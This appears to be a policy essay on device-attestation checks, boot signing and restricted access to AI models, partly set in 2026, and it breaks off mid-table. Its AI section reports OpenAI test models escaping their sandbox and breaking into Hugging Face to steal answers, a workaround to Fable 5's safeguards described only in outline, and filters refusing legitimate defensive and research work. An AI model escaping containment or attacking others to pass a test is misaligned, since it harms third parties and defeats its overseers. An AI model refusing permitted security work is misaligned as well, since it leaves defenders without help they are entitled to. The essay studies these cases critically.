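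*GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports that some GrapheneOS users could no longer log in to Revolut, a financial company, although its app still supported Android 9, released in 2018. GrapheneOS says Revolut cited security. If the concern is outdated software, it makes little sense to admit Android 9 and refuse a current system.

How much a refusal harms users depends on their alternatives. GrapheneOS users in Europe can make contactless payments with several other apps, but those in North America, about 35% of all users by the project's own estimate, have few options.

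The Wero case is unusual because the operator gave its reasons. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) describes a user's repost of a letter from the European Payments Initiative (EPI), which runs Wero. EPI argued that Android's hardware key attestation, the lower-level service that Play Integrity uses, can prove that a key is in protected hardware but cannot verify the app or the operating system. GrapheneOS maintains that hardware key attestation can verify both.

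On this point the other evidence favours GrapheneOS. Google's documentation describes key attestation as a way to verify a device's state and how it started up. *I-HITL* (2026), a proposal for having a person approve an AI agent's actions on a phone, uses key attestation to check that the correct app created a key. EPI's better argument is that Play Integrity offers additional signals, such as known malware or an unusual number of requests from one device. If EPI's fraud models depend on these signals, key attestation alone would not replace them. But users report making Wero payments on GrapheneOS through two other banks' apps, Triodos and N26. If those unconfirmed reports are right, Wero does not technically require every bank to refuse GrapheneOS.

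AI services could repeat the pattern. The design in *I-HITL* requires a certified device and a fresh Play Integrity verdict for every approval, so a GrapheneOS user could not approve their own agent's actions. In the forum thread *Play Integrity API question*, one GrapheneOS user lists ChatGPT among the apps on their phone that rely on Play Integrity. This single report does not show that OpenAI refuses custom operating systems.

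### European identity wallets and age checks

A customer can sometimes change banks but may have no alternative to a government's identity app. The Android app for the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet, which holds official documents on a phone, enforces Play Integrity. In February 2025, users posted on the app's public code repository asking the developers to remove the requirement. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, they reported that it excluded the custom systems GrapheneOS and LineageOS, phones with unlocked bootloaders and older devices.

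The EU's age-verification app drew the same criticism in July 2025 because it required an iPhone or a Google-approved Android device. Its developer, Scytales, replied that it was a white-label app, a template that others adapt and release under their own names. This makes it harder to see who is responsible for the requirement. A country can choose a different check, but if it keeps the default, it adopts Google's list of approved systems without deciding to.

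The German interior ministry's guidelines, by contrast, allow evidence other than Google's verdicts. GrapheneOS wants the EU to go further and ban the use of attestation to decide which operating systems are compatible. A ban would end these exclusions but also remove a check that banks and governments use against tampering. A narrower rule could require public services to accept any system that meets published security conditions, and to offer people whose phones don't meet them another way to use the service.

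### Accepting named systems by their boot keys

GrapheneOS proposes that operators use Android's hardware key attestation directly and keep their own list of accepted systems. It works as follows.

1. The operator's server sends a fresh challenge, and the app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a new key.
2. The hardware returns a signed certificate for that key. It identifies the app, the app's signer and version, the operating system's update level, and the key that verified the operating system at start-up, called the verified boot key.
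3. The server checks the chain of certificates up to Google's root and makes sure that Google has not revoked any of them.
4. The server looks at the boot state. "Verified" means the manufacturer's system, and "SelfSigned" means another system that the phone has verified with its own boot key.
5. For a SelfSigned phone, the server compares the boot key's fingerprint with a list that GrapheneOS publishes and signs.

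GrapheneOS's list covers 21 Pixel models and includes only devices that still receive proper security updates. The server can also read each phone's update level and apply the same limit to every phone, certified or not. This corrects both errors in the table above, because the outdated certified phone fails and the updated custom system passes.

Operators take on more work in return. They must add fingerprints when GrapheneOS supports new models, which will soon include phones from Motorola as well as Google. They must also keep up with changes to Google's root certificate, such as the one in February 2026. Play Integrity handles those changes for its users. Some certified phones have faulty hardware attestation, so GrapheneOS suggests running both checks and accepting a phone that passes either. Doing so avoids new exclusions but lets outdated certified phones back in through Play Integrity,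 unless the operator adds an update rule there too.

The remedy also helps fewer people than its supporters sometimes imply. It admits only official releases of systems that the operator has chosen to list. A researcher who changes GrapheneOS and signs the result with their own key fails because the fingerprint is different. Anyone with an unlocked bootloader also fails, and owners of phones that cannot be unlocked cannot install such a system. The check still relies on Google's root of trust, although GrapheneOS says its list could later include other roots.

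It is hard to tell how many operators have adopted the method, because an app that works on GrapheneOS may either accept its boot keys or have no device check. In replies to customers, ASN says it is looking into support for alternative systems with Wero but makes no commitment. A drafter who wants to rely on this remedy should ask the operator to demonstrate it on a phone.

### The dispute over Unified Attestation

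In March 2026, a group of European companies proposed Unified Attestation, an open-source alternative to Play Integrity. Volla, which makes phones, and Murena and iodé, which make custom Android systems, are backing it. App developers could rely on a shared service to recognise approved systems instead of each maintaining their own list.

GrapheneOS (2026) refused to take part, saying the arrangement would give these companies "veto power" over which apps work on its system. It objects that they would approve their own products while excluding others. It adds that the service depends on Android's existing hardware attestation, which already lets developers accept alternative systems. It also accuses the companies of reporting newer security updates than their products have. PiunikaWeb reports that GrapheneOS called on developers to boycott the project.

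GrapheneOS competes with these companies, so its claims about their products need independent evidence. It has considered suing Google, and in its own legal opinion both Play Integrity and Unified Attestation are illegal. Its objection to the governance of the list is stronger, because it would apply even if every member company were honest. A newcomer would still depend on its competitors if three other vendors made the decision instead of Google.

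However, GrapheneOS's own remedy has a weakness, because a small project has to persuade every operator if each keeps a separate list. GrapheneOS acknowledged this when it said that asking every app for permission was not the right solution. A shared list is meant to solve this problem, and it could do so without giving one vendor control over another if its maintainer sold no phones or operating systems, published the conditions for entry, and let rejected projects appeal.

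### An exclusion audit before launch

Google recommends that developers first collect verdicts without enforcing them, compare the results with known abuse, and then introduce restrictions gradually. It lists "generating AI content" as a moment when an app might check. An AI provider could turn this advice into an audit of both exclusion and abuse. The same procedure would work for a check on laptops or hardware security keys.

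1. Write down the purpose of the check in one sentence, such as "keep stolen accounts from using the cyber model". Name the evidence that would show whether someone poses that risk. If the sentence only says "ensure device integrity", the provider has described the check and still needs a reason for it.

2. List every check in the product, including those in outside libraries and any code that looks for root access. For each one, record who sets the standard and who can change it.

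3. Test real devices. For Android, the set should include a current certified phone, a certified phone without updates for more than a year, a phone with Android 12 or older, GrapheneOS with a locked bootloader, a custom system with an unlocked one, a company-managed phone, and a phone on which the app came from outside Google Play. Record the verdict, what the app does and the message the user sees.

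4. Run the check on real traffic for several weeks without refusing anyone. Turn on the optional verdicts, because the default one cannot separate a custom system from an emulator. Keep the records only as long as the audit needs them, since they describe people's devices.

5. Compare failures with confirmed abuse. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive. The check would fail 20,000 accounts, and 600 of those are abusive. The failing accounts are about three times as likely to be abusive as the others, which may sound like a good reason to block them. But blocking them would stop at most 6% of the abusive accounts and shut out 19,400 legitimate ones, or about 32 for each abusive account. In general, if a share *a* of the failing accounts is abusive, the check excludes (1 − *a*)/*a* legitimate accounts for each abusive one. The true cost is higher if abusers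 can switch to a device that passes.

6. Look for people whom the logs miss. Someone whose phone already cannot run the app will not appear in the traffic. Recruit testers from custom-system communities, security researchers and people with old phones, and ask them to complete the whole sign-up process.

7. Choose a response for each group of failures. An outdated phone might get a request to update, and a custom system might pass through its boot key. An unknown device might need a second sign-in step or have a lower usage limit. Vargas and colleagues also recommend alternative routes of this kind, to avoid locking out legitimate users. Refusal makes sense only where the earlier steps show that a milder response would not control the risk.

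8. Introduce the check gradually, and publish which systems it refuses and how to appeal. Someone with the authority to change the policy should read the appeals, since a support agent who can only repeat the rule cannot correct a wrongful exclusion.

9. Repeat the audit whenever the provider, a library or the supplier of the verdict changes the standard. Apps that passed such an audit in April 2025 would have needed another one in May.

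## What is lost when researchers are shut out: the AI cases of 2026

An exclusion audit can count the legitimate people who fail a check but cannot show what work they would have done. Most of the evidence on that loss comes from four episodes between June and August 2026. Only one involved a rule about who the user was. In the other three, AI companies' filters blocked requests because of their content, and trusted-access programmes offered some users a way past them. In all four, researchers could not use the strongest model for a task and had to find another tool or give up.

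### Fable 5's launch restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but with stricter safeguards; the company kept Mythos 5 for selected partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers examined each exchange. If they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

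Anthropic knew that many of these requests would be harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set a wide safety margin so that someone who found a small gap in the filter would probably reach only harmless material. In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that good and bad requests are often hard to tell apart. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic chose to release the model with this broad block because refining the classifier first would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months.

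On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that reduced biology fallbacks, where Fable 5 passes a request to another model, by about 85% in the company's tests. This figure is the closest these cases offer to a measure of excessive blocking. It implies that most earlier fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic was willing to allow once its classifier could recognise them. But the change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research.

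The security filter also became less strict. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding program could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with the next version. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them.

Fable 5 answered requests about advanced AI development itself, such as how to build the infrastructure to train large models, but hidden interventions made its answers worse. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page safety report and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users noticed within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. On 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".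 It said that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that API customers would receive a reason for any refusal.

Anthropic defended the restriction by citing its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes the company as saying that it did not want to help foreign adversaries erode the American lead in AI chips and software. Anthropic said it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to cover more ground. A hidden one "can be targeted much more narrowly", the company told WIRED for *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the reversal, so making the safeguard visible may have caused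 it to flag some honest researchers.

In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, says Anthropic lost more of his trust by restricting Fable 5 secretly than it would have by doing so openly. He could now test the model in his own work and know when the limits applied. He still objected to them because he thinks science needs many independent people to evaluate one another's ideas and cannot advance inside a single company. He wanted Anthropic to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards.

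The secrecy also threatened research on the model itself. Someone comparing models would have recorded the weakened answers as Fable 5's real ability. Anthropic's benchmark results include zeros on some tasks where the model's safeguards intervened. Readers can allow for those zeros because the company reports them, but an outside tester could not have corrected for an intervention that left no sign.

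### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government added its own restriction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

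The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an exploit. According to Fortune (2026), officials believed the workaround unlocked dangerous capabilities and did not accept Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second concern, that China might have gained access to Mythos.

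The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. According to Fortune, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An unnamed official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the export controls "a last resort". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official accuses the company of not taking the request seriously enough, while a source close to Anthropic says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

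Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including some of its own older and smaller ones, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the directive took little away from an attacker who could use another model.

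Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatories on 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later reported nearly 150. The signatories argued that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that defenders needed them. They asked for future restrictions to follow an open, scientific process. SC Media, a security news outlet, quotes two critics. Davi Ottenheimer said some signatories were playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners.

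Signatories had not read Amazon's paper, but Katie Moussouris had, because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She runs the firm Luta Security and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the paper shows ordinary defensive work, and that no fix could prevent that work without making the model worse for defenders. She compares the order with the controls on "intrusion software" added in 2013 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement. The wording of those controls accidentally covered incident response and vulnerability reporting, and she helped negotiate exemptions over several years.

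Later events partly support her. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so a fix was possible. But the company says, without giving a figure, that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Foreign organisations waited longer for the less restricted model. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released later in the year, was still available only to a set of US organisations.

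The order required a check that nobody could yet perform. It applied to foreign nationals, but the provider could not tell them apart from other users, so Americans lost access too. Checking users' locations would not have helped, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. An ordinary identity check might not have been enough either, since a driving licence usually does not establish citizenship. Businesses that had built products on the models would also have needed to check their own staff and customers.

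Officials may have wanted the shutdown. By Sacks's account, they had already asked for the model to be fixed or withdrawn, and Anthropic could obey the rule only by switching the model off. If an emergency justifies a withdrawal, officials should say so openly in the order, so that people can weigh the danger against the harm of a full shutdown. If the aim is only to exclude a particular group, the drafter should first find out how the provider would identify that group's members, how long it would need to build the check, and who would lose access in the meantime. In the first stage of restoring access, the check was feasible because the government approved organisations instead of asking Anthropic to sort individual users by nationality.

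In August, US senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days the public process and standards it uses to limit access to advanced models (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

In July, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets. The security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the agent had done. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the models' filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

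The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and Hugging Face ran this one on its own machines. The team finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have expected. The switch also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face.

The known loss is therefore a delay, but Hugging Face does not say how long it spent on the failed attempts or which commercial models it tried. It says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, where he said a company under attack cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue has an interest in that conclusion because his business depends on open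 models.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced, and the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

That access came too late for the initial investigation. Anthropic's current two-day target for decisions on its lowest tier would also be too slow for a company that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday. Incident responders need approval in advance, or a model they can run themselves, as Hugging Face now recommends. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material.

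The same incident also shows the risk of relaxing safeguards for trusted users. OpenAI was a known organisation with a legitimate purpose, and the models it was testing still attacked another company, so an identity check would not have prevented the attack.

Sacks cited the Hugging Face case as evidence that guardrails had "impaired defensive security". A month earlier he had defended the order against Fable 5, which led Anthropic to make its security filter stricter. A provider cannot satisfy both complaints with one setting for every user. Trusted access is an attempt to avoid that problem.

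### Testers who moved to open-weight models

Verified users have also reported refusals. Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin insurance company AnchorWatch, completed OpenAI's identity check, but months later its model refused to continue analysing code in which he had already reported a problem. He later gained access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defensive work, and was blocked again within 19 minutes. Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns* reports that he decided to return to Chinese open-weight models for his research.

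Hamilton also helped lead the Bitcoin Red Team, a volunteer group that formed after thieves used a flaw in Coldcard hardware wallets to steal more than $100 million. The group mainly used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By 8 August, it had scanned 501 projects and produced 7,958 findings, 1,280 of which it rated high or critical in severity.

Those numbers show that the group could do a great deal of work without full access to American models, but not what it missed. A finding may turn out not to be a real flaw. Maintainers confirmed many of the serious findings, but Bitcoin Magazine does not say how many findings were confirmed in total. The group also did not publish a comparison in which an unrestricted closed model scanned the same projects, so Kimi K3 might have found almost everything such a model would have, or much less.

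*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a smaller case outside the bitcoin industry. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the education company Coursera, wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent his team had released. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete it. One stopped early, leaving only partial results, and the other offered to continue with a less capable model. Ng's team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The team was checking its own public code, so it is hard to see whom the refusals protected, though a filter may be unable to confirm who owns a project.

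On 10 August, the Bitcoin Policy Institute published an open letter signed by more than 70 organisations in the digital-asset industry. The signatories asked AI companies to create clear trusted-access programmes for qualified defenders of open-source and digital-asset software. They wanted early access to models with strong security skills, enough computing power, secure places to review code, and direct contact with the companies' security teams. They treated identity checks as part of the solution, but Hamilton's experience shows that passing a check does not help if the model still refuses the same requests.

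### What nobody has counted

Most of this evidence is testimony and letters, often from people with something to gain. Ng promotes open models, the bitcoin companies want access, and Anthropic chose the outside expert who read Amazon's paper. Their accounts can still establish that particular refusals happened. Signatures show that many security professionals opposed the June order, but not how much work it stopped. Nobody has counted the research that people delayed, did badly or never started.

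The companies' figures do not fill this gap. An overall fallback rate of less than 5% of sessions can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If professional biologists accounted for 0.5% of sessions and met a fallback in every one, they would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate, even though the model was useless for their main work. The figures also leave out people who avoid the model. In a comment on Lambert's article, a researcher who works on AI models of genomes said they would not even try to talk to Fable 5.

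A provider could estimate the loss better by studying a few hundred blocked requests. Outside specialists would judge which ones came from legitimate work, and users who agreed to take part would say whether they finished the task elsewhere, finished it late or dropped it. Running some of the tasks on both the unrestricted model and the best open-weight model would show how much quality the users lost. The provider would also need to survey researchers who had stopped using the product.

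The benefit of blocking is just as hard to measure. Anthropic argues that capable attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and fraudsters have used its programmes for security researchers and students, so the concern is real. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a case that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Hugging Face complains that filters cannot tell responders from attackers, and the companies block both for the same reason.

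Anthropic says that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests to plan attacks, develop exploits and evade defences, and that the model complied with none of them. An external bounty programme also found no method that broadly defeated the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of testing. These results show that the filters are hard to get past, but they don't measure how many real attacks the filters prevented. In biology, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, a provider might reasonably accept many wrongful blocks even without proof that anyone has attempted an attack.

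### Displacement to open-weight models

A blocked user may switch to another tool instead of abandoning the task. When this happens, the restriction harms honest researchers less, because they can still do some of their work, but it is also less effective against attackers, who can switch too.

The effect on each group can be written as a simple comparison. Let *a* be the share of blocked requests that come from attackers, *H* the harm that one such request would cause, and *L* the value of one honest request. Honest users recover a share *r* of that value with a substitute, while attackers can still cause a share *q* of the harm. Blocking is worthwhile if

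*a* × *H* × (1 − *q*) > (1 − *a*) × *L* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose 1% of the blocked requests come from attackers, and both groups can get 80% of what they wanted elsewhere. Blocking is worthwhile only if an attacker's request would do more than 99 times as much harm as an honest one does good. If neither group had a substitute, the threshold would be the same, but both would lose five times as much. If attackers can get 90% elsewhere and honest users only 50%, the threshold rises to 495. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a provider needs to ask which group can switch more easily.

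The open letter's argument about Fable 5 depends on how much better the model was than its alternatives. If other models were nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, but it also harmed defenders less than the letter implied. If Fable 5 was much better, defenders lost more, but the government had a stronger reason to worry. The signatories can resolve this dilemma only if attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. That is plausible, because an attacker can ignore licences and company policies, while a defender may lack the hardware for a large open-weight model or work for an employer that forbids Chinese ones. But RUSI says closed models still have an advantage in the most difficult reasoning about exploits, so switching could also set back the most ambitious attackers.

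Some research can only be done on one particular model. A red-teamer cannot test Fable 5's safeguards on Kimi K3, and an auditor cannot check Anthropic's claims by studying GLM-5.2. Outsiders who relied on public access to study Fable 5 had to stop during the June shutdown. For them, *r* in the formula is zero, however good open-weight models become.

For other work, the lag between open-weight and closed models sets a rough limit on how long a restriction can help. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute that put the lag at four to seven months, depending on the measure. Kimi K3 appeared to be a significant advance on the mid-April open-weight models the institute examined. Uren also cites research showing that people can quickly remove open-weight models' safeguards. If the lag stayed the same, attackers could expect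 an unrestricted equivalent of Fable 5 between October 2026 and January 2027.

The months before attackers can get an open-weight model of similar strength help defenders only if defenders get the stronger model first. Anthropic's selected partners got it early and could use the time to fix flaws. But when Fable 5.1 came out, its verification programme for other defenders still covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic introduced the programme's current tiers in October, four months after Fable 5's launch. Some defenders may therefore have waited about as long for approved access as attackers would wait for a comparable open-weight model.

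A restriction does more harm and more good when the lag is longer, and governments may be about to lengthen it. In July, US officials threatened sanctions over Chinese companies' copying of American models, and Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting its own. Uren opposes an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models because they fill a gap that American companies have left. RUSI expects the June order to push other countries towards such models, since it showed that allies could lose access to an American one overnight. If these models became harder to obtain, filters on closed models would stop more attackers, but defenders like those at Hugging Face would have fewer alternatives when a filter blocked them by mistake.

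## Letting the owner turn the check off: secure boot and unverified apps

The simplest exemption lets a device's owner turn the check off without asking anyone. Personal computers have had this opt-out for secure boot since 2012, and in August 2026 Google introduced one for Android apps from developers it has not verified. Other makers have limited or removed their opt-outs.

### How secure boot decides what may start

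Secure boot restricts a computer to running software signed with an accepted key while it starts up. It is part of UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts a PC before the operating system loads. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024) describes the keys. The firmware holds a database of accepted keys and program hashes, called db, and another of forbidden ones, called dbx. A Key Exchange Key authorises changes to both. The Platform Key ranks above it and usually belongs to the manufacturer, but an owner can replace it.

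In practice, Microsoft decides which start-up programs most PCs accept. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, every ordinary PC certified for Windows 8 had to trust the company's certification authority, and therefore any start-up program that Microsoft signed. Microsoft got this role from manufacturers that wanted to sell PCs with Windows, not from the UEFI standard. Makers of competing operating systems therefore had to ask Microsoft for signatures.

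Linux distributions release new kernels often, and sending each one to Microsoft would be slow, so they send a small loader called shim, which rarely changes. A Linux PC with secure boot starts as follows.

1. The firmware checks shim against db and finds Microsoft's signature.
2. Shim checks the next loader against a certificate that the distribution, such as Red Hat or Ubuntu's maker Canonical, built into it.
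3. The loader uses shim to check the kernel in the same way, and the kernel starts.

Shim also accepts keys that the owner has added, called machine owner keys. *SoK* (2023), a survey of UEFI security, explains that this lets distributions use their own keys without relying solely on those in the firmware. Someone who has built their own kernel creates a key, asks the system to enrol it and sets a temporary password. After a restart, they confirm the request by entering that password on a screen that appears before Linux loads, so malware that had taken over the running system cannot confirm it for them.

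An owner who enrols a key this way still depends on Microsoft's signature on shim. Replacing the Platform Key and everything below it removes that dependence, but it takes skill. On some machines, the graphics card's firmware is signed with a Microsoft key, so an owner who deletes Microsoft's keys may be left with a blank screen. Turning secure boot off is much easier, but the computer then no longer checks its start-up software.

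### The Windows 8 rules for PCs and ARM devices

When Microsoft announced in 2011 that Windows 8 PCs would ship with secure boot turned on, Linux developers feared that owners would be unable to install other operating systems. Microsoft published its certification requirements that December, with opposite rules for two kinds of computer.

On PCs with x86 processors, manufacturers had to let users add signatures and turn secure boot off. The rule, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 8 Secure Boot ARM Hardware* (2012), required that a physically present user be able to turn secure boot off in the firmware settings without the private half of the Platform Key, and that no program be able to do so. Manufacturers therefore could not make owners request a code to turn it off, and malware could not turn it off on its own.

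The same document prohibited both options on devices with ARM processors. The Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free-software projects, concluded that an ARM device sold with Windows 8 would never run another operating system.

The PC rule worked largely as intended. Widely used Linux distributions start through shim with secure boot on, so many Linux users never turn it off. The option to do so matters more to people who study or change the system. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Overview*, anyone who wants to debug the Windows kernel or load test-signed drivers must turn off secure boot first.

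Some of the early criticism was still fair. Linux Magazine's *UEFI Developments* quotes the objection that people had worked hard to make installing Linux as easy as inserting a CD, and that having to change firmware settings would restrict it to more skilled users. Microsoft's overview also told owners that only the manufacturer could edit a PC's secure boot database, although Microsoft's certification rules required manufacturers to let users add to it. An owner who believed the overview would not have looked for a way to do so.

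The ARM devices ran Windows RT, a version of Windows that sold poorly. Microsoft stopped making its last RT tablet in 2015 and ended support in 2023. The Software Freedom Law Center's prediction failed only because Microsoft accidentally released a debugging policy that disabled the signature check. Researchers discovered this in 2016, and some owners used the policy to unlock their tablets. Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability and patched it. When support ended, owners who had installed the patches had a working tablet but no further updates and no approved way to install anything else. Later Windows laptops with ARM processors generally let the owner turn secure boot off.

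### When the requirement lapsed and the certificates expired

In 2015 Microsoft let manufacturers of Windows 10 PCs decide whether owners could turn secure boot off. The off switch remained common, though critics had expected it to disappear. Linux users, repair shops and companies with their own system images relied on it, and a manufacturer would have gained little by removing it. Some defaults did become stricter. In 2022 Lenovo sold laptops that trusted Microsoft's certificate for Windows but not its certificate for other companies' software, so shim, which many Linux systems use to start under secure boot, would not run until the owner changed a setting.

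A faulty Windows update in August 2024 showed why the option to turn secure boot off was still useful. The update blocked old, vulnerable Linux boot loaders. Microsoft meant it to skip PCs that had both Windows and Linux installed, but it failed to detect some of them, and Linux stopped starting on those machines. Owners could turn secure boot off, start Linux, remove the block and turn secure boot on again. Without that option, they would have had to wait for Microsoft or their Linux distribution to fix the problem.

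Expiring certificates have caused a slower problem. Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued the original secure boot certificates in 2011 and that the first expired on 24 June 2026. Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reports that all of them had expired by late October. PCs without the 2023 replacements still start, but they no longer receive fixes for their start-up software. One of the expired certificates, Microsoft's Key Exchange Key, authorises changes to the list of forbidden programs, so a PC without the new key will reject new entries on that list.

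Linux users may notice the change later. A new version of shim that carries only a 2023 signature will not start on a PC that has only the 2011 certificate. The manufacturer normally has to authorise the new Key Exchange Key with its Platform Key, and it may not do so for a model it stopped selling years ago. In that case, the owner can add the new certificate by hand or turn secure boot off. Unlike a firmware switch, an exemption that depends on someone else's signature needs maintenance for as long as people use the device.

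### Apple's computers and unlocked phones

Apple designed a more precise opt-out for Macs with Apple processors, sold since 2020. Each installed operating system has its own security policy. To change it, the owner shuts the Mac down, holds the power button to enter recovery mode and signs in with an account that has owner rights. The Mac's protected processor, the Secure Enclave, then signs the new policy.

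At the default setting, Full Security, the Mac runs only software that Apple was still approving when the owner installed it. Reduced Security also accepts older versions that Apple once signed. Permissive Security accepts a kernel the owner has built, and Asahi Linux, a volunteer project, uses this setting to run Linux on Macs. Each installed system has its own setting, so an owner can keep macOS at Full Security for banking and experiment on a second system on the same disk. On a PC, turning secure boot off affects every system on the machine. Apple offers nothing similar on the iPhone.

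Android makers differ widely in whether they let owners unlock the bootloader. Google allows it on Pixel phones, except those that some mobile carriers sell locked. The owner turns on a setting, connects the phone to a computer, enters a command and confirms it on the phone. Unlocking erases the owner's data, so a thief cannot reach the data by unlocking the phone this way. The owner can then install another operating system and lock the bootloader again with that system's key, as GrapheneOS users do.

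To unlock a Xiaomi phone, owners need an account and must apply through the company's app, which accepts a limited number of requests each day. They may then have to wait several days. Huawei used to issue unlock codes on request but stopped in 2018, so owners who had not yet asked for one lost the option on phones they had already bought. Samsung removed the unlock setting in 2025 with its One UI 8 software. These companies could restrict or remove unlocking on their own because no certification rule required them to offer it.

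### Android developer verification

In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android devices would install only apps from developers who had proved their identity and registered their apps. The rule applies to apps from any source, including sideloaded apps, which users install from a website or file rather than a store. According to TechSpot, F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, said that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. GrapheneOS is exempt because Google has not certified that operating system.

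Google's developer verification rule is meant to stop scammers from returning under a new name after Google removes a harmful app. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening, because Google confirms who the developer is without reviewing the app. Developers with a full account pay $25, show identification and prove they hold the key that signs their app.

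F-Droid warned that the rule could make independent app stores impossible to run and would make Google the gatekeeper for all Android apps, according to Android Authority. It also disputed the security argument because Google's own store has repeatedly distributed malware. This objection is only partly convincing. An identity check cannot make an app safe, and a criminal may borrow or buy an identity, but doing so repeatedly costs more than opening anonymous accounts. F-Droid's stronger point was about people who had done nothing wrong but could not or would not register, such as volunteers who publish under a pseudonym.

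Google responded by adding exemptions. By late 2026 an app could reach a certified phone in the following ways.

| Route | Government ID from the developer | Who can install the app | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | Yes | Anyone | Nothing new |
| Limited account | No | Up to 50 devices (20 until November 2026) | Accept the developer's invitation |
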